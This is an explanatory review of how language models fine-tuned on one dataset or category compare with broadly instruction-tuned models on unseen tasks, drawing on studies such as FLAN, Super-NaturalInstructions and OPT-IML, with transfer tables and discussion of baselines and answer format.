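# Instruction-tuned and dataset-specialised language models on unseen reasoning categories

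## What is compared and what counts as unseen

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Developers first train it for a long time on general text, then fine-tune it in shorter stages on material chosen for a purpose. A team that wants help with arithmetic word problems can fine-tune a model on those alone, or on a mix that also includes logic puzzles, translation, summaries and dozens of other tasks, usually with a written instruction attached to each example. People often expect the narrowly trained model to do well on its own kind of problem and badly on others, and the broadly trained one to do better on average. Many studies address this, but they are hard to compare because they differ in which models they test and what they count as a new problem.

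### From base model to fine-tuned model

The first stage is pretraining. Developers feed the network web pages, books, papers and code, and adjust it to predict each token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. The result is usually called a base model, the term used in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the field. A training example at this stage is a stretch of text. *OPT-IML* (Iyer, Lin and colleagues, 2022), a study from Meta AI, includes one in which somebody suggests ways to liven up a reading group: "You could play card games. Watch some comedy. Ask the members." The passage contains no question or answer, and the network is trained to predict every word of it.

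That makes base models awkward to test. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on the later training stages, states, "A base model does not answer you." The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of a base model that, when asked for the capital of France, may continue by asking for the capital of Germany.

Fine-tuning changes this. In supervised fine-tuning each example has a source, such as a question, and a target, the answer to reproduce. The model still predicts the next token, but only the target counts towards the error. Iyer and colleagues minimise, over all examples,

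loss = −Σ log p(target token | source, earlier target tokens),

which falls as the given answers become more probable. The target may be a bare answer, or it may include a reasoning trace, the written steps that lead to the answer, often the work of a stronger model. Reinforcement learning supplies no target to copy. The model produces its own attempts, a program checks them, and correct ones earn a reward. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, use the simplest scheme, 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for anything else.

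A specialist is a model fine-tuned on one dataset or one category of problems. A category is a group of datasets or questions that a benchmark's authors treat as one kind of problem. Mishra, Finlayson and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned a separate model on each of the 23 mathematical tasks in their benchmark, *Līla*. In one basic-maths example, Sara picks 45 pears and Sally picks 11, and the target output is a short Python program that prints the total.

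A multi-task model trains on many tasks, so its data might mix the pears example with an item from COPA, a test of everyday cause and effect. The item's premise is that a terrorist set off a bomb, and the options are that the bomb exploded or that someone deactivated it. In the bare format of *CrossFit* (2021), a collection of 160 language tasks, the input contains the premise and both options with no description of the task, and the target output is "The bomb exploded."

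An instruction-tuned model is a multi-task model whose training examples each include a written instruction. In *Super-NaturalInstructions* (2022), a collection of more than 1,600 tasks, the same COPA item begins with a few lines of instruction to choose the more plausible cause or effect of the premise and reply "1" or "2". The premise and options follow as before, and the target is "1". Modern developers also wrap the instruction and the reply in special markers. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, explain that these markers matter because pretraining text should contain none of them, while in fine-tuning data a successful reply always follows them.

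Whether to train with instructions is a separate choice from how many tasks to train on. Gupta, Sawant and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction Tuned Models are Quick Learners*, note that instructions can accompany one task as well as many, and *Specialist or Generalist?* (2023) observes that specialists in fields such as translation or medical questions typically train on data in the same instructional format as the broad models. Specialists can also start from models that already follow instructions. Gupta and colleagues built specialists for 119 tasks from a model already instruction-tuned on 757 others, and Cao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Reasoning Paradigms Induce Out-of-Domain Generalization in Language Models*, built logic specialists from a model that already followed instructions. A comparison between a specialist and an instruction-tuned model can therefore vary the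 breadth of the data, the presence of instructions and the starting model all at once, in which case the result can't be attributed to any one of them.

### Three levels of unseen

For a specialist model trained on one collection of addition and subtraction problems, the least demanding test uses new questions from the same collection. Mishra and colleagues create this kind of test by randomly splitting each task's questions into 70% for training, 10% for development and 20% for testing. The test questions are new, but they come from the same sources and have the same style as the training questions.

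A harder test uses a new dataset from a category seen in training, such as word problems that require the same arithmetic but come from a different collection. To set up this test, Mishra and colleagues randomly assigned each task's datasets to either training or a separate test set, and left out tasks with only one dataset.

A held-out category, from which the model saw no fine-tuning data, seems a harder test still, as when an arithmetic specialist faces logic puzzles. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma and colleagues, 2021), the Google paper that introduced the instruction-tuned model FLAN, counts a dataset as unseen only if no dataset from any category it belongs to was used in tuning. Some earlier work had excluded only the dataset itself. The stricter rule requires a separate model for each test category, tuned on all the others. It still allows leakage (overlap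 between fine-tuning data and a test that is presented as unseen) where two categories resemble each other. Iyer and colleagues measure one model at all three levels.

Whether a test task counts as a held-out category or only a new dataset depends on how finely tasks are categorised. *CrossFit* sorts its tasks into categories and sub-categories, and in four of its eight train-test splits the training and test tasks come from different sub-categories of the same category. These splits hold out a category if each sub-category is treated as its own category, but otherwise they only test on new datasets.

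The terminology adds to the confusion, because many papers call both situations "out of distribution" (OOD). In *Līla* the label means the same skill in a different dataset. In the study by Cao and colleagues, where the D stands for "domain", it means training on abduction (reasoning back from an observation to its likeliest explanation) and testing on deduction. A model could pass one test and fail the other, and both results would be labelled OOD. In *Estimating Semantic Similarity between In-Domain and Out-of-Domain Samples*, Pokharel and Agrawal (2023) surveyed 18 papers and found no settled usage. Of the eleven that simply trained on one dataset and tested on another, six said "out of domain" and five "out of distribution". Three others used one term or the other for two subsets of a single dataset.

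*Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes new inputs to a familiar task from new tasks, which again does not separate a new dataset from a held-out category. Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) offer better terms in *REASONING GYM*, a library of puzzle generators for reinforcement learning. They use "intra-domain transfer" for tests on a new task from the training category and "cross-domain transfer" for tests on a new category.

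### The transfer matrix

These results fit in a transfer matrix, a table with training categories as rows, test categories as columns and scores in the cells. A(s,t) is the percentage of questions in test category t that a model fine-tuned on category s answers correctly. The diagonal cells, where s = t, are in-category tests, which use new questions from the category the model trained on. The other cells in a specialist's row are tests on held-out categories. *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) used such a matrix for image classifiers that learn one task after another, so the model in the fifth row has trained on five tasks. Here, the model in each row is fine-tuned separately from the same starting model.

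Raw scores mix skill with difficulty, since some categories are easy even without fine-tuning. The gain takes that out:

G(s,t) = A(s,t) − A(base,t).

A positive gain means that training on s helped with t, and a negative one that it did damage. With K categories, the in-category mean is the average of the K diagonal cells, and the off-category mean is the average of the K(K−1) specialist cells off the diagonal. The macro average of a row is a mean in which each category counts equally, whatever its size. Where a category holds several datasets, authors average inside the category first. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025), a paper on pretraining data, writes this two-step average as

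macro average = (1/|C|) Σ_c [ (1/|T_c|) Σ_t score(t) ],

where C is the set of categories and T_c the set of tests in category c. Without the inner step, a category with twenty tests would outvote a category with two.

Gains are measured against a base model's reasoning score, but Chan and colleagues doubt that this score means much, because nothing in pretraining favours right answers over wrong ones. A textbook may print a wrong answer to explain the mistake, and a model that continues a question that way is doing what it was trained to do. Part of a measured gain may therefore come from the model learning to answer questions at all. Cheng and colleagues guarded against this by training each model until its validation score levelled off and by repeating the experiment on a larger model that follows instructions better.

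Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026), in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, found that base models beat their instruction-tuned versions by up to 32.67% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, when the prompt contained no worked examples. The instruction-tuned models caught up only when the prompt included examples.

In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) started four training runs from the same base model, and the first-step scores on a 500-question mathematics test ranged from 36.4% to 41.8%. A gain of three or four points means little against that 5.4-point spread. Stojanovski and colleagues subtract the score of a model that already follows instructions, so their gains measure something different from those of Cheng and colleagues, who start from base models.

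### An invented example

The table below uses made-up numbers for three categories. It includes a base model that scores 40 on each category, one specialist per category, and a single model fine-tuned on all three. The bottom row covers three models, each trained on two categories and tested on the third.

| Fine-tuning data | Arithmetic | Logic | Commonsense | Macro average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
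| None (base model) | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40.0 |
| Arithmetic | 80 | 45 | 35 | 53.3 |
| Logic | 42 | 85 | 35 | 54.0 |
| Commonsense | 38 | 38 | 75 | 50.3 |
| All three | 65 | 65 | 62 | 64.0 |
| The other two categories | 50 | 52 | 48 | 50.0 |

The all-category model scores below the matching specialist in every category, by 15 points in arithmetic, 20 in logic and 13 in commonsense. Its macro average is 64.0, while the matched specialists average 80. But across all three categories the specialists average only 53.3, 54.0 and 50.3, because two of the three categories are outside each one's specialty. The all-category model is therefore the better choice when one model must handle every question, but sending each question to its specialist is better when all three can be kept and the question type is known in advance.

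The comparison also depends on macro averaging. If the test had 1,000 arithmetic questions and 100 of each other kind, and the experimenter pooled them, the arithmetic specialist would score 73.3 and the all-category model about 64.8, even though every cell in the table would stay the same.

The all-category model had training data from every column, so its 64.0 measures how well one model holds several trained skills, not how it performs on unseen categories. The leave-one-out models in the bottom row are each tested on a category missing from their training data. They average 50.0, ten points above the base model. The fair comparison is with the specialists' off-category mean of 38.8, which is slightly worse than no fine-tuning. Comparing 50.0 with the specialists' row means would wrongly put the leave-one-out models last, because those means include home cells. Even in the fair comparison,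 the leave-one-out models may have trained on twice as much data, so quantity rather than variety could explain their lead. The same problem arises in real matrices. Cheng and colleagues, for example, gave each specialist 3,000 examples and their mixed model 18,000.

The claim under examination draws on findings such as that of *Super-NaturalInstructions*, whose instruction-tuned models generally beat untuned ones on unseen tasks while still trailing well behind models with supervised training on those tasks. It packs three statements into one:

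- Specialists win at home: A(s,s) is higher than the broad model's score in column s.
- Specialists fail elsewhere: off the diagonal, G(s,t) is near zero or negative.
- Broad tuning wins on average: the broad model's macro average is higher than any specialist's. A stronger version adds that broad tuning also wins on categories that neither model trained on.

All of them hold in the invented table, but they need not all hold at once. If every off-diagonal specialist score rose to 60 and the other scores stayed the same, the specialists would still win on their own categories but would no longer fail on the others. Their row means would rise to 66.7, 68.3 and 65.0, all above the unchanged mean of the all-category model.

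## Models fine-tuned on one dataset and tested on others

Researchers test whether specialised models fail outside their own category by fine-tuning a model on one dataset and testing it on several others. They record the scores in a transfer matrix. Kejriwal and Shen (2020) did this with five commonsense reasoning benchmarks in *Do Fine-tuned Commonsense Language Models Really Generalize?* The best systems on the public leaderboards then scored between 83% and 94% on these benchmarks.

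### Five commonsense benchmarks

Kejriwal and Shen took an existing system built on RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, trained a separate copy on each of five multiple-choice benchmarks, and tested every copy on all five. An aNLI question gives two observations and two hypotheses that might explain them. HellaSwag offers four continuations of a scene. PIQA covers practical physics, such as whether to remove soap scum from a shower door with bed sheets or dryer sheets. Social IQA has three options per question, about people's motives and reactions, and CycIC has five, on matters from dates to the sizes of objects. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with random guessing in the bottom row.

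| Fine-tuned on | aNLI | HellaSwag | PIQA | Social IQA | CycIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| aNLI | 81.9 | 61.1 | 70.2 | 53.1 | 44.2 |
| HellaSwag | 68.1 | 83.5 | 69.9 | 51.5 | 35.1 |
| PIQA | 68.0 | 56.4 | 75.6 | 51.0 | 37.1 |
| Social IQA | 68.8 | 60.4 | 68.7 | 76.9 | 50.8 |
| CycIC | 62.8 | 49.0 | 62.8 | 49.3 | 81.1 |
| Random guessing | 50.0 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 33.3 | 20.0 |

The specialists average 79.8 on their own benchmarks and 56.9 on the others. In every column the matched specialist, the one trained on the test benchmark itself, beats the other four by a statistically significant margin. Kejriwal and Shen expressed each drop as a share of the matched specialist's score:

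performance loss = (A(t,t) − A(s,t)) / A(t,t).

The loss ranges from 7% for the aNLI specialist on PIQA to 57% for the HellaSwag specialist on CycIC. The two researchers expected narrow benchmarks such as PIQA and Social IQA to show the largest losses, but PIQA showed the smallest.

Differences in chance accuracy account for some of that. A model reduced to guessing would still score 50 on PIQA, a loss of 34%, but only 20 on CycIC, a loss of 75%. Kejriwal and Shen concluded that the number of options could not be the full explanation, since Social IQA, with three options, usually shows larger losses than HellaSwag, with four. Their point holds after correcting for chance. The aNLI specialist loses 55% of a matched specialist's margin over guessing on Social IQA and 38% on HellaSwag.

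They also suspected that the models might favour certain options whatever the question, because the four outside specialists always picked the same wrong answer when all four missed an aNLI or PIQA question. This suspicion is weaker, since those questions have only two options, so models that all miss a question must pick the same wrong answer.

The study doesn't report a score for RoBERTa before fine-tuning, so it can't show whether training on one benchmark helped or hurt performance on another. Random guessing is probably a fair substitute, because RoBERTa isn't trained to choose between options until it is fine-tuned. All twenty scores on benchmarks a model wasn't fine-tuned on are at least 12 points above guessing. If that is the right baseline, the fine-tuned models transferred a good deal of skill to the other benchmarks, and the answer to the title's question is less pessimistic than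 the paper's conclusion.

### Three outcomes behind "transfers poorly"

Researchers use "transfers poorly" for three different outcomes:

- Harm: the specialist scores below the base model, so G(s,t) is negative.
- No transfer: the specialist and the base model score about the same.
- Partial transfer: the specialist beats the base model but stays far below the matched specialist.

Suppose a base model scores 40 on a test dataset and a specialist fine-tuned on that dataset scores 85. A user would be better off with the base model than with a specialist from another dataset that scores 30, but better off with the specialist if it scores 55, even though 30, 40 and 55 all look poor next to 85. Some specialists do about as well as the matched one, which is full transfer and needs its own label. Kejriwal and Shen's twenty results are all partial transfer, if guessing is the right baseline.

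In *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer*, Krishna, Naik and colleagues (2025) report the base-model scores that the older study lacks. They fine-tuned nine copies of the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 base model, each on 10,000 examples from a different dataset. The datasets cover mathematics, code, paraphrase, toxicity, product and film reviews, and inference (whether one sentence follows from another). If differences of up to two points count as no change, 10 of the 72 scores on datasets a model was not trained on are worse than the base model's, and the rest divide about evenly between no change and some gain.

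All ten cases of harm are on tests of sentiment in reviews. In the worst case, the inference specialist scored 5.85% on reviews from the shopping site Flipkart, compared with 63.55% for the base model. No specialist lost more than two points on mathematics, code or inference, but the base model's low scores on some of these tests left little room for a drop. It scored 9.78% on GSM8K's word problems and 6.36% on Goat, a test of arithmetic with large numbers.

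Most gains were partial, and some occurred in only one direction. The code specialist scored 19.18% on GSM8K, about twice the base model's score but well below the mathematics specialist's 44.96%. The mathematics specialist did not improve on code, scoring 20.50% against the base model's 21.55%. The code specialist even beat the Goat specialist on GSM8K, although Goat is also a mathematics dataset. Krishna and colleagues point to answer length. Goat's answers are short, while the code dataset's are about as long as worked solutions to word problems, and a fine-tuned model gives answers on new tasks that are similar in length to those it was trained on.

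### Choosing a label and writing a text

In *Unveiling the Generalization Power of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied Llama-2-7B on five tasks. The model generates free text for summarisation and for writing a question to fit a given answer, and chooses a label for sentiment analysis, paraphrase detection and natural language inference. The team trained specialised models on 2,000, 4,000 or 6,000 examples and compared them with the untuned model, which was usually given a few worked examples in its prompt.

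When the task stayed the same and only the dataset changed, the result depended on the type of task. Fine-tuning harmed the summarisers trained on short news summaries, which did worse than the untuned model on CNN/DailyMail articles and peer reviews, and the question-writing models, which did worse on new material. Sentiment specialists matched the untuned model on new reviews, so their training did not transfer. Paraphrase and inference specialists beat it on new datasets, which is at least partial transfer, but there were no specialists trained on those datasets to show how much better they could have done.

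Models tuned to choose labels scored almost zero at summarising and question writing on ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with a reference text, because they mostly wrote class labels instead of summaries or questions. Models tuned to write text generally did not lower classification scores, and tuning on summaries raised the inference score considerably. Effects between tasks of the same type varied. Tuning on sentiment lowered inference scores, and tuning on question writing lowered summarising scores, but tuning on summaries barely affected question writing.

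The scoring explains part of this asymmetry. On classification tests, Yang and colleagues took the permitted label with the highest probability as the model's answer, so a model fine-tuned on summarising gave a valid label even if it would otherwise have written a paragraph. A model fine-tuned on classification had to write the summary itself when tested on summarising.

### Towers and pyramids

A fairer test of whether a skill transfers would use the same form of answer in both tasks. Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in *Testing the limits of fine-tuning to improve reasoning in vision language models*, using the 2-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2-VL, which takes images as well as text. Their dataset, Cubeworld, consists of images of coloured blocks generated in a physics simulator. In the intuitive physics task, the model sees a tower and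 answers whether it will fall. In the causal reasoning task, it sees a pyramid with one red block and answers whether any other block would fall if the red one were not there. Both tasks require a "Yes" or "No" answer, and the researchers compared the probabilities of those two words. They fine-tuned on 10,000 image-question pairs and averaged the results over three runs.

The untuned models performed at around chance. After tuning, the larger model scored between 61% and 91% on the block sizes it had trained with. No model tuned on one task did well on the other, even though the two are closely related, because answering the pyramid question requires judging whether the remaining blocks would stand. The answer format is unlikely to explain this failure to transfer, since it was the same throughout. The authors suggest that the models may have learned visual cues that work for only one kind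 of picture.

A joint model trained on 5,000 examples from each task did nearly as well on each task as the model that specialised in it. Its training set was the same size as each specialist's, so the amount of data can't explain why it beat each specialist on the task that specialist hadn't seen. This comparison doesn't test transfer, however, because the joint model had trained on both tasks.

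In the tower task, models transferred better to taller simulated towers than to photographs of real wooden ones. Models trained on towers of two to four blocks got worse as the towers grew, but they still beat the untuned model on towers of five to seven. They also matched the models trained on those taller towers, which counts as full transfer, although the taller towers were hard to learn from and the matched specialists were weak. On photographs, the specialist trained on two to four simulated blocks beat chance only for four-block towers, and specialists fell below chance at some sizes. The joint models did somewhat better on the photographs, but not at every size.

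### Training on reasoning traces

The specialised models described so far mostly learned from bare answers or short texts. In *The Quest for Efficient Reasoning*, Zhang, Khan and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark for distillation, in which a small model trains on reasoning traces written by a larger one. In one experiment they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on one dataset and tested it on a related one. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. For WebArena, where the model carries out instructions on websites, it gives the percentage of completed tasks.

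| Fine-tuned on | Tested on | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | BoolQ | 54.75 | 64.16 |
| ARC | OpenBookQA | 74.58 | 81.60 |
| ANLI | e-SNLI | 49.74 | 59.75 |
| GSM8K | GSM8K, reversed | 16.74 | 38.89 |
| GSM8K | MATH | 9.32 | 8.75 |
| MATH | GSM8K | 19.64 | 80.74 |
| WebArena, hard | WebArena, easy | 14.18 | 19.90 |
| WebArena, easy | WebArena, hard | 2.44 | 11.95 |

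Tuning on a different dataset beat no tuning in seven of these eight pairs. Both datasets in each pair belong to one broad category, such as commonsense questions or mathematics, so the tests involve a new dataset but not a held-out category. These tests are easier than the step from towers to pyramids, which is consistent with the better results. Most pairs have no matched specialist, so the gains count as at least partial transfer.

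Zhang and colleagues trained specialists for two mathematics datasets, GSM8K and MATH, from the same model. MATH contains competition problems, which are harder than GSM8K's. The MATH specialist scored 80.74 on GSM8K, above the 76.35 of the best GSM8K specialist, so this counts as full transfer. Fine-tuning on GSM8K changed the MATH score from 9.32 to 8.75, while the best MATH specialist scored 36.84. Zhang and colleagues call this change a decrease, but it amounts to fewer than 30 questions out of 5,000, so it counts as no transfer.

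Surprisingly, a model that solves at most 37% of MATH after training on MATH quadruples its score on a different test. It could probably do some of the arithmetic already, and the traces may mainly have taught it to write out its steps and finish with a usable answer. The results on GSM8K itself also suggest this. The specialist trained and tested on GSM8K scored only 24.30 with plain traces, but 76.35 with traces that also worked each problem backwards.

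Zhang and colleagues also tested two pairs of visual question-answering datasets. Training on OK-VQA left the Visual-CoT score almost unchanged (44.62 against 44.52), while training on Visual-CoT lowered the OK-VQA score from 42.10 to 38.90. The drop may be much larger, since another table in the same paper lists the untuned OK-VQA score as 65.60.

One-way transfer also appears in *Knowledge Distillation for LLM-Based Human Activity Recognition in Homes* (2026), which tests small models that infer what people are doing at home. A Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters, trained on reasoning examples from the MuRAL dataset, scored 32.05% on the Marble dataset, almost the same as the 32.38% of the model trained on Marble. The scores are F1, which balances missed activities against false alarms. The model trained on Marble scored only 9.66% on MuRAL, about a point below the untuned model and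 far below the 50.68% of the model trained on MuRAL. The paper recommends training on sufficiently rich datasets. A difference in richness would also fit the transfer from MATH to GSM8K, but in the WebArena experiments, training on hard tasks improved results on easy ones and vice versa.

### Answer format as a rival explanation

A model fine-tuned on one dataset may fail a new test because it lacks the skill or because it answers in the wrong form. Wang, Si and colleagues (2022), in *Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization*, call the second problem format specialisation. They fine-tuned mT5, a 13-billion-parameter model from Google, on an inference task with only two possible answers, "True" and "False", and tested it on trivia questions during training. After 300 training steps, 90% of its answers to the trivia questions were "True" or "False". After 500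 steps, it also answered "True" or "False" more than 99% of the time when asked to translate English into German.

The team then shuffled the answers in the training data, which kept their format but removed any connection between question and answer. At the start of training, the shuffled data pushed the model's parameters in almost the same direction as the real data did. By step 400 the two directions had little in common, so the model had learned the format of the answers before their content.

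Wang and colleagues separated learning a task's format from learning its skill. They first froze the model and trained a short string of adjustable vectors, placed before every input, to absorb the format. Then they froze the vectors and trained the model itself. They removed the vectors when testing on other tasks. The resulting specialists did about as well on their own task as ordinarily fine-tuned ones and lost much less performance on other tasks. The inference specialist became better at summarising than the model had been before any tuning. In that case, the harm came from learning the format, and the skill transferred.

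Yang and colleagues found a similar but less complete effect in their classifiers. Every prompt in their first experiments began with "###", which may have led a fine-tuned model to treat any new task as the one it was trained on. With differently worded prompts, the sentiment classifier produced summaries but still failed to write questions. Adding worked examples to the training prompts also reduced the damage that classification training did to text generation, but usually lowered the classifiers' scores on their own tasks.

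The trouble also appears after broader training. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *ALERT*, tuned Meta's OPT models, with 1.3 billion and 13 billion parameters, on ten datasets together. They tested them on 20 datasets covering ten reasoning skills, with five differently built prompts for each. The models tuned on bare answers scored below the untuned ones when an answer had to match the reference exactly, but above them when the scoring ignored capitals, punctuation and extra spaces.

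Yu and colleagues also found that tuning made scores vary more between prompt templates, and they concluded that the models had overfitted to the templates in their training data. Models trained on answers with explanations varied less than those trained on answers alone, though still more than the untuned models. They also gained more in accuracy. With the best template for each dataset, the 13-billion-parameter version gained 12.64 points on exact matches. Improvements in particular skills did not closely follow what the training data covered. Tuning improved analogical reasoning, which was absent from all ten training datasets, while the smaller model trained on answers alone lost 3.5 ROUGE-L points on logical reasoning, which was included.

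How much format matters may depend on the starting model. *Amuro and Char* (2024) fine-tuned models at successive stages of pretraining. Matching the test format to the training format was crucial for models from the early stages, but models from later stages could still follow instructions even when fine-tuned without instructions.

In a follow-up, *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?*, Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) asked the newer Qwen3-VL-8B to move a block onto or towards the centre of a tower by giving distances as whole numbers. The best possible score was 20. A model tuned on worked answers to give only the sideways distance scored −5 when the task also required a height. That is the penalty for an unreadable answer, so the model evidently never gave the second number. The model trained to give both distances scored 19.316 when only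 the sideways one was needed. Answer format largely explains these two results, but the results on the yes-or-no questions about towers and pyramids show that it can't account for every failure.

That explanation does not apply to another pair in the same experiment, where both tasks require a single number for the sideways move. In the first task the misplaced block sits on top of the tower, and in the second it stands on the floor beside it. A model that scored a perfect 20 on the first task scored −0.256 on the second. Another model, trained by reinforcement learning to give both distances, scored 5.396 when the task called for only one. Counting only its readable answers raised the score to 12.772, still well below the 19.998 scored by the specialist trained on that task.

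## Instruction tuning tested on held-out task categories

Models specialised on one dataset often do poorly on unfamiliar problems, but that doesn't prove a broadly tuned model would do better. To find out, researchers fine-tune a model on every task category except one and then test it on the category they left out.

### Leaving one category out

Wei and colleagues built FLAN in 2021 from 62 public text datasets. They sorted the datasets into 12 groups by type of task, including translation, sentiment analysis and natural language inference, and wrote ten instruction templates for each dataset. To test the model on natural language inference, they removed all the inference datasets and tuned the base model on a mix of examples from the other groups. They then gave the tuned model inference questions with an instruction but no worked examples (zero-shot testing). They repeated this process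 from the untuned model for each of the other test categories.

The base model, LaMDA-PT, has 137 billion parameters. Like other base models, it tended to continue an instruction instead of following it, so the team tested it with prompts that look like unfinished text, written for GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter base model.

The table compares the untuned model with FLAN, which was tested without worked examples and whose scores are averaged over its templates. Scores are percentages of correct answers, except for translation, which is scored with BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation.

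| Held-out category | Test | Untuned | Untuned, with worked examples | FLAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | CB | 42.9 | 34.4 | 64.1 |
| Inference | ANLI, round 1 | 39.6 | 39.0 | 47.7 |
| Reading comprehension | OpenBookQA | 41.8 | 50.6 | 77.4 |
| Reading comprehension | BoolQ | 81.0 | 80.0 | 80.2 |
| Questions from memory | ARC, challenge set | 42.0 | 49.4 | 61.7 |
| Commonsense | StoryCloze | 79.5 | 83.7 | 92.2 |
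| Pronoun resolution | Winogrande | 68.3 | 68.4 | 67.3 |
| Translation | French to English | 7.2 | 34.7 | 35.5 |
| Translation | English to Romanian | 3.5 | 22.9 | 16.7 |

FLAN gained most on tests where the untuned model had trouble identifying the task. In translation, a few worked examples brought the untuned model level with FLAN or ahead of it, so it must already have learned a good deal of French and Romanian. Examples helped less elsewhere. Across 14 of the classification datasets, they raised the untuned model's average from 50.5 to 54.2, closing about a third of the gap to FLAN, which averaged 60.9 without examples.

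Instruction tuning helped little on tasks that already resembled ordinary text continuation. FLAN beat the untuned model on only three of seven commonsense and pronoun tasks, many of which ask the model to finish a sentence. On ReCoRD, a reading test that also requires commonsense, FLAN averaged 67.8, compared with 87.6 for the untuned model with one worked example. Wei and colleagues concluded that instructions are largely redundant for tasks like these.

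### Breadth, instructions and model size

Wei and colleagues tested whether tuning on more task categories improves performance on unseen ones. They held out inference, commonsense and answering questions from memory, and tuned models on one to seven of the other categories, adding those with the most datasets first. The average score on the three held-out categories rose with each addition except sentiment analysis, and it was still rising at seven. The broader models therefore scored higher than the specialist, the model tuned on a single category, on tasks from categories that none of them had trained on.

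All the models trained for 30,000 steps, so the models tuned on more task groups did not train for longer. They saw a wider range of examples, but because the team added the groups in a fixed order, it is unclear which group helped most. Using up to four datasets per group instead of one improved the held-out average by almost 10%, while extra instruction templates made little difference.

*Super-NaturalInstructions* varied the number of training tasks and the number of examples per task separately, which makes their effects easier to distinguish. It tuned a 3-billion-parameter version of Google's T5 model on up to 757 tasks. Each doubling of the number of tasks raised the score on unseen tasks by roughly the same amount, but adding examples stopped helping after 64 per task. This makes it less likely that broadly tuned models do better only because they train on more data.

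The instructions also contributed to the results. Wei and colleagues tuned one model on inputs and outputs alone, and another on inputs labelled with the name of the task and dataset. The average score over four held-out categories was 55.2 with instructions, 46.6 with names and 37.3 with neither. The test prompts all contained instructions, so the models tuned without them also faced an unfamiliar format. However, the model tuned on names still averaged only 47.0 when it was tested with names instead.

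Wei and colleagues repeated the experiment with models of 422 million, 2 billion, 8 billion, 68 billion and 137 billion parameters. Tuning improved held-out scores for the two largest but lowered them for the other three. The researchers suggest that learning about 40 training tasks used up the small models' capacity, leaving them worse at new tasks.

Later results make that explanation doubtful. The 3-billion-parameter T5 in *Super-NaturalInstructions* was trained on far more tasks and scored 54.3 ROUGE-L on unseen ones, while an untuned 11-billion-parameter T5 scored 30.2. Even the 770-million-parameter T5, tuned on all 757 tasks, scored 48.0, higher than GPT-3's 45.0. The two studies differ in architecture, training tasks and test format (the T5 models were given two worked examples), so it is hard to say which difference removed the reversal.

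Iyer and colleagues found no reversal in their OPT-IML models either, but their main comparisons used models with 30 billion and 175 billion parameters, well above the sizes at which Wei and colleagues saw harm. Tuning their 1.3-billion-parameter model on all their tasks raised its zero-shot score on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, from 23.5 to 34.9, but lowered its score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, from 27.9 to 26.5.

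### How far instruction tuning falls short of training on the task

FLAN's results show that instruction tuning improves on no tuning, but not how much further a model could improve. To estimate that, *Super-NaturalInstructions* held out 12 of its 76 task types, which contain 154 tasks, 119 of them in English. It tuned an 11-billion-parameter T5 on 757 other tasks and called the result Tk-Instruct. For an upper bound, it fine-tuned the same T5 on the 119 English test tasks, with 1,000 examples of each. The other models in the next table had only a definition of the task and two worked examples to rely on.

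| Method | ROUGE-L on 119 unseen English tasks |
|---|---|
| Copying the answer from a worked example | 28.5 |
| T5, untuned | 30.2 |
| GPT-3, untuned | 45.0 |
| InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-tuned GPT-3 | 52.1 |
| Tk-Instruct | 62.0 |
| T5 trained on the test tasks | 74.3 |

Tk-Instruct scored 31.8 points above the untuned T5 and 12.3 points below the T5 trained on the test tasks, so tuning on other tasks produced about 72% of the gain from training on the test tasks themselves. In every held-out task type, it beat all the other models that had not trained on the test tasks. T0, another T5 model tuned on many tasks, scored only 32.3. The researchers suspect that T0's training prompts were too different from theirs.

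The 31.8-point gain overstates how much skill tuning added to the model. The untuned T5 did little better than a program that copies an answer from a worked example, so it was probably failing to attempt many of the tasks. GPT-3 handled the same prompts much better without tuning. The 12.3-point shortfall is measured against a single model trained on all 119 test tasks together, so it shows how much the tuned model loses by not having seen those tasks. It doesn't show that specialists are better.

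The shortfall was larger in other languages. On 35 unseen non-English tasks, the multilingual version of Tk-Instruct scored 66.1, while a model trained on those tasks scored 94.0. Copying the answer from a worked example scored 50.3, so the multilingual model closed little more than a third of the gap between copying and training on the tasks.

### Fully and partly held-out categories

Tk-Instruct's test tasks came only from types missing from its training data, whereas Iyer and colleagues tested one model on all three levels of unseen data. They merged eight collections into 1,991 tasks in more than 100 categories. For testing, they held out some categories entirely, some datasets from certain other categories, and some questions from a selection of the training tasks.

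The table gives their 30-billion-parameter model's validation scores, with no worked examples and with five. Most are ROUGE-L, while MMLU is plain accuracy.

| What the model had seen | Category | No examples | Five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the category | Cause and effect | 63.5 | 62.5 |
| | Grammar correction | 86.1 | 87.5 |
| | Stereotype detection | 58.9 | 82.3 |
| | Word analogy | 17.2 | 57.8 |
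| Other datasets from the category | Reasoning | 2.6 | 20.4 |
| | MMLU | 41.5 | 37.0 |
| | Question answering | 69.3 | 59.0 |
| | Summarisation | 18.1 | not tested |
| | Toxic language | 60.0 | 70.0 |
| The same tasks, other questions | Dialogue | 16.1 | 15.8 |
| | Question answering | 87.6 | 83.5 |
| | Summarisation | 31.3 | not tested |

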